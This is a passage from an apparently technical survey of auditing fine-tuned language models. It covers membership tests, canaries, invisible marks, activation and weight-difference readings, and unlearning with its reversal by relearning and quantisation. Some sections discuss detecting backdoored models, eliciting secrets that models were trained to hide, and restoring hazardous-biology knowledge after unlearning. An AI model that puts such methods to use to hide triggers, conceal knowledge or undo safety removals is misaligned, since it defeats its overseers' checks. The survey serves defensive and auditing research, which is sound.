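With 100 documents and a permitted share of 10%, the auditor may list 20 documents if the twentieth-lowest p-value is 0.02 or less. In collections where half the documents were training data, this procedure found about three quarters of the medical training records but less than a third of the educational ones. An agency might therefore establish that a model was trained on its archive but be unable to identify which reports were used.

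The limit on false entries holds only if the documents known to be outside the training data resemble the suspect documents that were also outside it. When Niu and colleagues deliberately put too many long answers in the medical comparison set, the share of false entries rose above 10% in collections with few training records.

### Fingerprints that survive paraphrasing

A developer who wants to hide the use of a dataset can reword it before training. In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a dispute in which a developer fine-tunes a model on an online clinic's conversations with patients but claims to have used conversations written by ChatGPT. A common membership test wrongly indicated that the model had trained on the ChatGPT conversations, even when the clinic's conversations had not been reworded.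 The model predicted the ChatGPT conversations better than the real ones because the artificial text was simpler.

The researchers instead compare the clinic's dataset with a large sample of the model's output. They start with almost empty prompts, then prompt the model with altered versions of its own answers. They avoid prompts from the clinic's files because these could lead any model to imitate the clinic. They score how similar the two sets of text are in meaning and word choice, from 0 to 1. They report that the method works even if the developer paraphrases the data or uses the fine-tuned model to train a second one.

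The score separates some sources by a narrow margin. When Huang and colleagues compared datasets directly, a paraphrased version of the clinic's conversations scored 0.97 against the original, and the ChatGPT conversations scored 0.587, just below their dividing line of 0.6. The method also identifies the source of the training data without showing which records were used. In one of their tests, the auditor's reference conversations came from the same clinic as the training data but shared no records with it, and the score was 0.99. This helps a clinic that doesn't know which files somebody stole, but it is a drawback for a reviewer checking that an agency trained only on its unclassified reports, because the agency's secret reports may have much the same style and vocabulary.

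### Can such a test prove anything about somebody else's model?

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that an ordinary membership test can't prove a developer trained on a particular document. The accuser would have to show that the test would rarely flag the document if the developer had trained the same model without it. The only direct way to measure that rate is to train such models, and an outsider has neither the rest of the training data nor the money.

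Documents written after the model's training are a usual substitute, but they differ from older ones in topic and vocabulary, as Cebere and colleagues describe. An auditor can reduce the difference by comparing documents from just before and just after the date the developer stopped collecting data. But this works only for documents from around that date, and the developer may have copied the relevant website a year earlier, before those documents were written.

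Another substitute is a version of the document that nobody published. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne" in their text, because encyclopedias, reviews and fan sites use the name often. A reviewer who tested a model for a secret report's codename would have the same problem if cleared documents also mention it.

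Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, add that the tests often flag records that were not in the training data but closely resemble one that was. The tests can detect that a model has memorised a group of similar records, but they can't reliably identify which of those records it was trained on. This matters less if a test flags one draft of a secret report when the model was trained on an earlier one, since the agency has to worry about a leak either way. It matters more if the model was trained on one patient's letter and the test flags another patient with a similar history, because the second patient is then wrongly linked to the clinic.

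A developer's training log may not prove that a record was left out of training. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows that a model's owner can forge a log in which the model appears to have been trained without the disputed record, and can do this for any record in the dataset. A log is therefore stronger evidence if an independent party received a copy during training than if the owner produces it after an accusation.

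### Canaries

Zhang and colleagues accept a test in which the data owner plants something random beforehand. Suppose an agency makes up 1,000 depot numbers, draws one at random, adds a sentence containing it to an archive and never uses the other 999. Later it obtains a suspect model and measures the model's loss on the sentence with each of the 1,000 numbers. If the planted number has the lowest loss, the agency concludes that the model trained on the archive.

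The chance of a false alarm is easy to calculate. A model that has had no contact with the archive may prefer some numbers to others, but its preferences can't depend on which one the agency drew. Only one number can rank first, so the planted one does so with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. In general, if the agency accepts any of the top k places among N candidates:

false-positive rate ≤ k / N

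This calculation does not require comparison models or knowledge of the other training data. It is valid only if the number did not influence anything else the model may have been trained on, so the canary should be meaningless and nobody should quote it.

An owner can also plant canaries in its own fine-tuning data to measure how much the model retains. Ranking a canary against alternatives is more sensitive than asking the model to print it, which is what Noor and colleagues did in their extraction tests. For example, the adapter that Tan and colleagues trained might well rank a code that appeared only once in its training data near the top. The result applies to secrets that resemble the canaries, so random numbers are a good stand-in for passwords but not for the substance of a report.

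### Documents with invisible marks

Ranking by loss requires token probabilities, which many services don't provide. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) presents a mark that a document's owner can detect from a model's text answers alone. The mark consists of Unicode characters that take up no space on the screen, so the visible wording stays the same. The owner scatters its two parts, a cue and a reply, between the words in alternate sections of a document. A model trained on enough marked documents learns to produce the reply after the cue.

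A trusted third party gives the owner a set of candidate marks, and the owner picks one at random. To test a model, the owner prompts it with text containing the chosen mark's cue and counts how often the mark's reply appears, then does the same for each unused mark. The k/N limit on false alarms applies here too.

Li and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning two seven-billion-parameter models on sets of 1,000 blog posts, poems or news articles. When each set included 40 to 60 marked documents, they detected the marks 96.7% of the time. In more than 100,000 prompts, no model produced the reply linked to an unused mark. With only ten marked documents, the reply almost never appeared, and one mark failed completely in a set of news articles with 40 marked documents.

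An agency could give each compartment of its archive a different mark and later check whether a model had trained on any of them. The marks survived six standard programs for cleaning training data, but anyone who knows about them can strip them out in seconds, and rewriting the documents also removes them. Li and colleagues tested adapters and warn that other kinds of training may weaken the signal. If the model gives the reply that a mark is meant to trigger, the agency has strong evidence that it trained on marked documents. If it doesn't, the model may still have trained on them, because the developer may have used only a few documents or cleaned the text first.

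### Drawing the training records at random

The objection by Zhang and colleagues concerns models that somebody else trained. They agree that a membership test is sound when the tester controls the training data, and the owner of a fine-tuned model does. Before training, the owner can toss a coin for each of 2,000 reports and train only on those that come up heads. The other thousand or so then differ from the training reports only by chance, so any systematic difference in how well the model predicts the two groups must come from the training. Auditors use the same design to check claims of differential privacy, and it can supply the comparison records for testing a model after unlearning.

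The owner should keep related records together when choosing which to train on and which to withhold. If a patient has six letters, all six should go into the training data or all stay out, and the same applies to the drafts of a report. Otherwise the training data may contain a near-copy of a withheld record, and the test will count a correct detection as a false alarm.

A recipient who doesn't trust the owner will want proof that the draw was random. The two parties can generate the random numbers jointly, and the owner can give the recipient a cryptographic hash of the resulting list before training starts. The owner can't change the list afterwards without changing the hash.

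Small datasets limit what the owner can prove. If the test flags none of 1,000 withheld reports, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the false-positive rate. With a true-positive rate of 5%, the owner can say only that a positive result multiplies the odds of membership by at least about 17. To support the factor of 50 in the earlier example, the test would have to flag none of 3,000 withheld reports. An owner who can't withhold that many can train several trial models on random halves of the data, pool their test results, and then train the final model on all the data. The pooled results apply to the training method, and the final model may differ somewhat.

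Randomisation makes the error rates trustworthy, but a weak attack can still miss exposed records. On one image task, an earlier attack found none of the training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while LiRA found 27.6% of them in the same models. An owner who relied on the earlier attack would not have learned that more than a quarter of the records were exposed, even with a sound experiment and an accurate false-positive rate.

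## Comparing weights and internal activations with the original model

A membership test needs a record to test. A recipient who holds the weights of both the fine-tuned model and its base model can start without one, because subtracting one model from the other isolates what the fine-tuning changed. The recipient can subtract the weights themselves or the activations that each model computes as it processes text:

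weight difference = fine-tuned weights − base weights

activation difference = fine-tuned model's activations on a text − base model's activations on the same text

The weight difference is the sum of all the training updates, and an adapter stores it compactly. A recipient who has the base model can recover the changes from a merged adapter, apart from rounding error, by subtracting the base weights. Someone who can only query the trained model can't do this because they can't see its weights.

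### Reading the topic from unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as absorbing a set of invented facts or giving bad medical advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. These averages contained a constant shift towards the subject of the fine-tuning data.

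They interpreted this push in two ways. First, they inserted it into a short prompt and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. Second, they amplified it and added it to the model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests. For a model trained on invented facts about baking, the first method produced words such as "culinary", and the second made the model answer a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about cakes.

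An AI agent that received these readings and could ask the models five questions identified the broad topic for 91% of them. An agent without the readings did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. A score of at least 4 out of 5 requires specifics as well as the topic, and the first agent reached it for only 30% of the models and the second for 1%. For an agency, though, the topic alone may be a secret, such as when the reports used to train a model mostly concern one port.

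Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the weight difference. They use singular value decomposition, which splits the difference for each weight matrix into a ranked list of simple changes:

weight difference = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one pattern in the matrix's input (v) and adds one pattern to its output (u), with strength σ. The researchers kept the 20 strongest output patterns, or directions, from each of two matrices per layer. They ran a million conversations through three popular models and checked which conversations matched each direction most and least. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had directions for emoji and for Chinese political essays, and all three models had directions for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

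One of the three models, OLMo, has public training data, so the researchers could check their results. About 0.1% of its fine-tuning examples concerned Midjourney, and three directions matched that topic. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the examples, but no direction matched it. The method can therefore miss a topic that is in the training data. It also needs suitable text to interpret a direction, so an auditor whose conversations never mention convoys won't discover that a direction responds to them.

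The same directions can expose material that an owner has tried to remove. They flagged 36% to 95% of answers on the supposedly erased topics in three models after unlearning. Zhong and Raghunathan restored 77% of one model's original performance on a test of hazardous biology by adjusting its activations along these directions.

### From the topic to specific facts

A recipient can get more detail by comparing the two models' outputs, which requires only token probabilities. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, generate text by choosing tokens according to this score:

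score = (1 + β) × log(fine-tuned probability) − β × log(base probability)

The number β sets how strongly to amplify the difference between the two models' predictions. Suppose that after the word "The", the fine-tuned model gives "convoy" a probability of 10% and "first" 30%, while the base model gives them 0.1% and 30%. Ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned model would pick "first" three times as often as "convoy". With β at 1, each token's chance is proportional to its fine-tuned probability squared, divided by its base probability. This gives 10 for "convoy" and 0.3 for "first", so "convoy" is about 33 times as likely as "first". The attacker doesn't need to guess the subject, because each sample starts from an empty prompt or a single word such as "The".

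The researchers tried this on 20 models, covering five sets of invented facts. It scored at least 4 out of 5 on 16 of the models, and a score of 4 required at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms. The method Minder and colleagues used averaged 2.4 on the same scale. On the smaller models, the new method took an average of 17 seconds instead of 48 minutes.

It also recovered things that nobody had meant to teach the models. The AI that wrote the training documents had reused an invented expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, in several unrelated subjects. She appeared in 56% of the documents on drug approval and 48% of the text generated from the models trained on them. The name of an analyst who signs most of an agency's reports could leak in the same way. But how often a name appears in the output is a poor guide to how often it appears in the training data. Rodriguez also appeared in 49%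 of the text from the baking models, although only 0.5% of their training documents mention her.

Each set of documents covered 5 to 15 invented facts, so most facts probably appeared many times. The results are therefore weaker evidence about a fact that appears only once, such as a departure time in a single report. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) also compares output scores, but on unrelated text, and lists the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. It found more than a third of the biases planted in its test models without searching for any particular one.

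### Facts that a model won't state

Some models use information that they don't reveal when asked. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to give hints about a secret word, to answer as if the user were a particular gender, or to follow an encoded instruction, and in each case not to reveal the secret. A smaller auditor model then tried to guess the secret. Its guesses improved when it was given the words that the trained model's activations favoured partway through the computation. The words favoured by the base model's activations gave almost no help, so the information came from the fine-tuning.

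Simple prompting worked even better. When the researchers began the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:", the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and the encoded instruction. Almost every method failed to find the secret word when the prompts asked for it directly. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a question without using the secret, so the secret need not appear in its activations. A reviewer looking for a codename should therefore read the activations both while the model refuses to reveal the codename and while it does work that depends on it.

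*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) presents a way for an auditor to ask about a model's activations in plain English. An activation oracle is a copy of the base model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. On a set of secret-word models, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals.

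Their next test is closer to a leak of personal data. They fine-tuned models on 500 invented biographies and interviews for each of 100 fictional people. Then they gave each model only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for the person's favourite food or sport. The oracle was right about 14% of the time for the openly available models and 35% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. But the fine-tuned models were right more than 80% of the time when the researchers asked them directly. An owner who used only the oracle would have badly underestimated what the models retained. The oracle also often guesses when it should express uncertainty, and its answers don't reliably show how confident it is.

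A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, uses two models. One describes an activation in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The pair is trained to make the rebuilt activation closely match the original. The English description replaces the numerical code that an ordinary autoencoder would use (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied the tool to activation differences and recovered the secret word for most of the test models. The best readings came from tokens before the user's question, so the auditor didn't have to ask anything relevant.

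On three models trained to give harmful advice, an auditing agent averaged 3.55 out of 5 with the older tool, the readings devised by Minder and colleagues. It averaged 3.18 with an activation oracle and 2.67 with the autoencoder, both newer tools, and 1.80 with queries alone.

### Searching for the documents

None of these methods returns a training document. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, come closest, by searching a large collection of public text for passages that would have changed the base model in the same way. For each passage, their program computes the training step it would cause, then builds up a set whose combined steps point from the base weights towards the fine-tuned ones. To test the set, they trained a new model on it and measured its accuracy:

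| Task | Random public text | Selected public text | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news by topic | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| Sorting encyclopedia entries | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Judging film reviews | 55% | 64% | 81% |

The selected passages were substitutes that taught much of the same skill as the real data, but by the researchers' measures of wording and meaning, they were only slightly more similar to that data than random passages were. Such substitutes may still harm a company whose advantage lies in how well its model performs a task, even if its real data isn't recovered.

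As the researchers increased the share of real training data in the collection, the selected set came closer to the original. A recipient who holds a stolen archive, or a partner with copies of some files, might therefore use the method to find out which documents the company trained on. These results come from small models fine-tuned on 10,000 short examples, and the attacker needs the base weights and some knowledge of the training method.

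### How narrow training exaggerates the traces

Most of these test models learned from documents on a single subject. Minder and colleagues argue that this produces the constant push, because a model trained only on documents about baking can lower its loss by always leaning towards baking. When they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem in an early draft, where internal readings looked unrealistically good until they added ten unrelated examples for every one containing the secret.

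A thousand intelligence reports or discharge letters probably fall somewhere in between, because they share a format and a field but differ in content. Minder and colleagues found weaker, partly detectable traces in models trained for a professional domain.

Adding ordinary data to the training set makes the trace harder to read, but it doesn't necessarily remove the facts the model learned. In the mixing experiment, two of the three models retained the invented facts fairly well while the traces faded. In the third, a Llama model, both the trace and the retention of the facts declined. An owner who dilutes the training data and then finds no trace may therefore have made the test ineffective while the secret remains in the weights.

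Very heavy fine-tuning causes a different problem. Blasi Núñez and colleagues could not use their autoencoder on a version of Qwen trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code, because that version's activations had moved too far from those of the original.

### When the tool supplies the answer

A probe, meaning any tool that reads information from activations, may find a pattern that plays no part in the model's behaviour. Removing the pattern can test whether it does. When Minder and colleagues removed the constant push from three models, all three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) also isolated internal directions that cause the fine-tuned behaviour in ten test models. Whether the model uses a pattern matters less for a release decision, because a patient's diagnosis that a recipient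 can read from the activations is a leak either way.

The problem is more serious if the information came from the probe or the prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that on common tests, a model that saw only the input text matched or outperformed tools that read activations. If a hospital gives its model a letter listing HIV drugs and a probe reports HIV, the probe may only have reconstructed the list and inferred the diagnosis from it. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by supplying only a name.

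Tools can also be biased towards particular answers. The autoencoder tested by Blasi Núñez and colleagues mentioned "book" for nearly every model, so its success on the model whose secret word was "book" is very weak evidence that it detected the secret. Running the tool on a comparison model that doesn't contain the secret, as in the tests of counterfactual memorisation, can reveal this bias. The classifier that Goel and colleagues used on unlearned models needs the same control.

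An oracle may also make the opposite error, which is harder to catch, by failing to mention a concept that is present in the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) therefore distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words.

### What the comparison adds to a release check

If a codename turns up in the difference between the models, but not when the owner runs the same tool on a comparison model, it almost certainly came from the fine-tuning data. The main advantage over extraction attacks and membership tests is that the owner may find the codename without having thought to test for it. This helps with incidental material, such as the name Dr. Rodriguez, that a list of known secrets would leave out.

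Finding nothing in a weight comparison is weak evidence that nothing is there. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes a language model that read a one-page summary of each weight change to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and none of 80 clean ones. It flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters, although it caught 41 when it compared outputs instead. The adapters had changed only the attention layers, and one of the summary's main tables covered a part of the model they had not changed. An owner who had seen only the first set of results could easily have trusted the summary for adapters too.

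The recipient's success often depends on having the base model. In experiments by Brzozowski and colleagues, subtracting the base model's predictions raised the average score for a model with 32 billion weights from 1.8 to 3.5 out of 5, because a large model's general knowledge otherwise obscures the effects of fine-tuning. The document search by Morris and colleagues requires the base weights. Zhong and Raghunathan tried their method on the fine-tuned weights alone, and detection ranged from perfect on some models to almost random on others.

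An owner who trained a private base model therefore has a reason not to publish it, though a closely related model may work nearly as well for the recipient. Minder and colleagues could still identify the topic when they subtracted a version of the model from before its chat training. Most organisations fine-tune a public model such as Llama or Qwen, so the recipient can download the base model. If such an organisation offers its model as a service, it can at least block the method of Brzozowski and colleagues by returning text without token probabilities.

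## Unlearning and how its success is verified

If tests show that a model has retained a codename or a patient's diagnosis, its owner may try to remove that information instead of cancelling the transfer. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Researchers call that data the forget set, and the rest of the training data the retain set. Someone has to specify the forget set first, so unlearning can't target a secret that nobody has noticed.

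### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training shuffles the documents at random, so the same documents can produce many different models, some more probable than others. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same models, with the same probabilities, as training on the retain set alone. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) gives the formal definition. Retraining from scratch without the forget set satisfies it, and an owner who divided the data into shards before training may need to retrain only on the affected shards.

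Approximate unlearning starts from the trained weights and tries to get close to the same result with much less computation. A few approximate methods are certified, which means that somebody has proved a limit on the remaining difference. For any possible outcome:

probability with the unlearned model ≤ e^ε × (probability with a retrained model) + δ

The same must hold with the two models exchanged. The number ε limits how far the models can differ, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, no outcome is more than about 2.7 times as likely with one model as with the other. A positive membership test could then raise the odds that the model was once trained on the data by a factor of about 2.7 at most. The limit applies to the forget set as a whole, which suits an agency that wants to remove 200 reports containing the same codename.

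Most of these proofs don't apply to language models, because they assume a loss with a much simpler shape. The usual methods for language models are therefore heuristic and guarantee nothing. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) compared certified and heuristic methods on an image collection and on Shakespeare's text. They added a random half of some candidate batches to the training data, trained a model, unlearned those batches, and tried to guess from the finished model which batches it had trained on. They then calculated a minimum value for ε from the number of correct guesses over many runs. The minimums were very small for the certified methods but often exceeded 50 for the heuristic ones. An ε of 50 allows a factor of e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, which is too loose to give any protection. This test can refute a claimed guarantee but can't prove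 one, because the true ε may be higher than the calculated minimum.

### How the approximate methods change the weights

Ordinary training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient ascent does the opposite for the forget set:

new weight = old weight + (learning rate × gradient)

Each step makes "dawn" less probable after "The convoy will leave at". The loss has no upper limit, so the steps never shrink to nothing, and they damage the model's predictions for other text that depends on the same weights. Engineers therefore usually add ordinary training on the retain set. This combination, called gradient difference, minimises:

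−(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

The number α sets how strongly the program protects the rest of the model.

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, weakens the push as the passage becomes less probable. Its inventors adapted it from a way of training models on preferred and rejected answers, and it treats the forget set as rejected answers. Let R be the passage's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. The NPO loss in Xiao, Xu and colleagues' *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) is equivalent to:

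(2/β) × log(1 + R^β)

Each step is 2R^β/(1 + R^β) times as strong as a gradient ascent step, where R is the passage's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. β controls how quickly the steps weaken as R falls. At the start R is 1, so the two steps are equally strong. If β is 1 and the passage has become 99 times less probable, the step is only 2% as strong and barely changes the passage's probability.

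Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the model's activations instead of its output. When the model processes text from the forget set, the program pushes the activations h at certain layers towards a fixed random vector u, by minimising:

‖h − c·u‖²

The constant c sets the size of the target. A second term keeps the activations for the retain set close to their original values. Later layers then receive something like noise instead of information about convoys.

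Engineers can also train a model on wrong answers, such as "The convoy will leave at noon". *K-Bench* (2026) describes another group of methods, which leave the weights unchanged and alter the prompt, activations or output while the model runs. Like output filters, these methods offer no protection once a recipient has the weights.

### Questions, retrained models and membership tests

The usual way to check whether unlearning worked is to ask the model about the forgotten data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, used a benchmark that combines several such checks. They applied six versions of gradient ascent and NPO to models fine-tuned on BBC news articles or on the Harry Potter novels. They scored how closely each model's continuation of a forgotten passage matched the original and how well the model answered questions about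 the content. They also ran a membership test, and they asked questions about the retain set to see whether the model was still useful.

The target scores are those of a model retrained without the removed text. A model trained without the novels scored 14.3 out of 100 for continuing their text and 28.9 for answering questions about them, while the model trained on them scored 99.8 and 59.4. A score of zero is therefore too low, and a recipient may be able to infer from it what the owner tried to remove. Membership tests can show the same overshoot. On the news articles, Zhang and colleagues used a scale on which a retrained model scores 0. The original model scored about −100, a clear sign that it had trained on the articles. One version of NPO moved the score to +107, about as far from 0 in the other direction.

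Comparing an unlearned model with one retrained without the sensitive data is of little use to an owner deciding whether to release a particular model, because the owner could release the retrained one instead. The comparison is more useful for choosing an unlearning method, for example by trying several on a small model first.

Test results can also depend on how the questions are worded. *TULIP* (2026) reports that the scores of NPO and a simplified version of it fell sharply when testers rephrased the questions. Both methods make particular answers less likely after particular questions, so the model may still give those answers when the questions are worded differently.

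### Relearning from a few related facts

A recipient who holds the weights can train them further. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, based a stricter test on this. They reasoned that if a method only stops a model from producing facts, retraining it on some of those facts may bring back the others. The test has five steps:

1. Collect facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
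2. Divide them at random into five groups.
3. Apply unlearning to all five.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on four of the groups.
5. Ask multiple-choice questions about the fifth.

The four groups contain no information about the fifth, so if the model answers questions about the fifth much better than chance, the answers must still have been in the weights. Deeb and Roger summarise the result as a recovery rate:

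recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model on the fifth group) / (accuracy of the original model on the fifth group)

Both models go through the same retraining first. When the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on other subjects during unlearning, the recovery rate for facts from the original pretraining was at least 88% with gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Retraining still brought back much of the forgotten material after stronger unlearning, even when RMU had reduced accuracy on other subjects to 25%.

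Deeb and Roger got a different result for fine-tuned facts, which matter more to the owner of a fine-tuned model. They trained models on random birthdays of invented people and then tried to remove the birthdays. The recovery rate was below 35% with gradient difference and with training on wrong answers, and since accuracy can't exceed 100%, these models answered fewer than 35% of the questions correctly. A model that had never trained on the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining, so little can have been left to recover. But the recovery rate stayed high with RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easier to reverse, but this was their only dataset of fine-tuned facts.

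To check that the test works, they also built a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. The test could still miss facts if an unlearning method hid each one in a different part of the model, because restoring some facts might then not restore the rest.

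An agency would struggle to find facts as independent as random birthdays. Intelligence reports repeat one another, so retraining on four groups of reports may teach the model part of the fifth. The agency can measure this effect by retraining a model that had never been trained on any of the reports in the same way, as Deeb and Roger did for the birthdays.

### Compressing the weights

A recipient may undo unlearning without even trying. People often quantise a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. In simple quantisation to N bits, the program rounds every weight in a group to the nearest multiple of a step:

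step = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 2^(N−1)

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8 and unlearning has changed another weight from 0.32 to 0.34. With 4 bits the rounding step is 0.1, so both values become 0.3 and the change disappears. With 8 bits the step is 0.00625, and the values become about 0.319 and 0.338, which preserves most of the change.

Unlearning methods usually make small changes on purpose, so as not to damage the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues found that methods which protected the retain set left 21% of the forgotten knowledge in place on average, but 83% after 4-bit quantisation. Their scores for continuing the Harry Potter text show how uneven the effect was:

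| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without them | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on the retain set | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, keeping predictions on the retain set close to the original | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO, with training on the retain set | 0.4 | 66.0 |

Gradient ascent alone seems to pass, but the resulting model also scored zero on questions about the retain set and was useless. At 8 bits, the models behaved much as they did at full precision. Two more elaborate 4-bit methods, which use sample text to adjust the rounding, gave nearly the same results on the news articles as simple rounding.

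These models had learned the news articles and novels through fine-tuning, so the birthday results are weak evidence that fine-tuned material is easy to remove.

Zhang and colleagues tried to make the changes large enough to survive rounding. They used a higher learning rate, but only on the parts of the model with the largest gradients for the forget set. With NPO, the score after 4-bit quantisation fell from 66.0 to zero. But with one version of gradient ascent, the model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2, and the results depended heavily on the settings.

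Quantisation can also damage a model, and a tester might mistake the damage for successful unlearning. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026), which compares 20 measures of unlearning on 150 models, reports that two measures of reproduced text fell for many models after 4-bit quantisation. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a framework for testing models that handle images as well as text, adds a set of control questions to detect such damage. A rise in correct answers about the forgotten data counts as recovery only if the answers to the control questions haven't changed by a similar amount. The tester must also keep the forgotten data out of any sample text used to adjust the rounding.

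### What newer methods achieve

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for why relearning is so easy. A model's activations vary a lot along a few directions, which many different texts share, and only slightly along many others. Unlearning mostly changes activations along the shared directions. Relearning changes the same ones, even when the attacker uses different facts, and often reverses more than 90% of the effect there. In their simplified mathematical model, the share that relearning reverses along one direction is:

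share reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−c × v × T)

Here v is the variance along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps, and c is a constant. If c × v × T = 3, relearning reverses 95% of the change. The same number of steps reverses only 3% of the change along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method therefore ignores the shared directions when it computes the unlearning loss. They ran Deeb and Roger's test with multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, where guessing gives 25%:

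| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6% | not tested |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| Disrupting the feed-forward layers, with an earlier filter on the gradients | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| The same, with the new method added | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Relearning restored about 91% of the original model's advantage over guessing after RMU, but only about 20% after the best combination. The model's score on a standard test of general knowledge fell only slightly, from 65.1% to 64.7%.

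In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) reached a similar diagnosis and filtered the weight updates instead. After an attacker retrained the model, the reduction in the probability of the forgotten answers was 4 to 40 times as large with their method as with five common alternatives, on three models and five datasets. An attacker who knew how the method worked did no better than one who used ordinary fine-tuning. They left out knowledge that researchers had inserted by fine-tuning, because it might make unlearning look more robust than it is. That is reasonable for studying hazardous knowledge from pretraining, but it leaves the owner of a fine-tuned model without direct evidence of how well the method removes what fine-tuning added.

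Quantisation is still a problem for some recent methods. The method in *TULIP* changes the weights along a single direction and withstands 8-bit quantisation, but it weakens at 4 bits. The method in *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) updates only selected layers, and the paper reports that 4-bit quantisation generally leaves more memorised text than 8-bit. An owner should therefore run the 4-bit test even on a model treated with a new method.

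### Distilling the unlearned model into a fresh one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, began with an idealised case. They trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages until the two almost agreed. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one relearned it much faster than the English-only one learned it. A model can therefore produce almost the same outputs as a model trained without the unwanted data and still retain much of what it was supposed to lose.

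A third model started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. This suggested that an owner without a retrained model could use an unlearned model as the teacher. The student model copies the teacher's outputs but doesn't receive its weights. Lee and colleagues tried this with teachers unlearned by gradient difference, RMU and a method that makes the teacher's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. In every case, the student resisted relearning better than its teacher.

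Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computation, so they also tested a compromise that damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

A larger α erases more of the old weights but requires more training to repair the model. At the strongest setting, the model was as robust as one retrained on perfectly filtered data and took 60% to 80% as much computation. The researchers had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data as wanted or unwanted.

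The results were weaker on a real model, Google's Gemma 2 2B. In tests of hazardous knowledge, the method made the model more resistant to relearning, but the model scored 4.88% lower on general knowledge. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they distilled the model too briefly, using text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data.

Distillation into fresh weights reduces the owner's problem because sensitive data can reach the student only through the teacher's outputs on the distillation text, and the owner can choose text already cleared for the recipient. Some risk remains because the teacher supplies a probability for every possible token at every position, and these probabilities may carry traces of the sensitive data. An owner who fine-tuned a public model could also start the student from a clean copy of that model, which would take far less training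 than starting from random weights. Lee and colleagues did not test this variant.

### Measuring what remains in the activations

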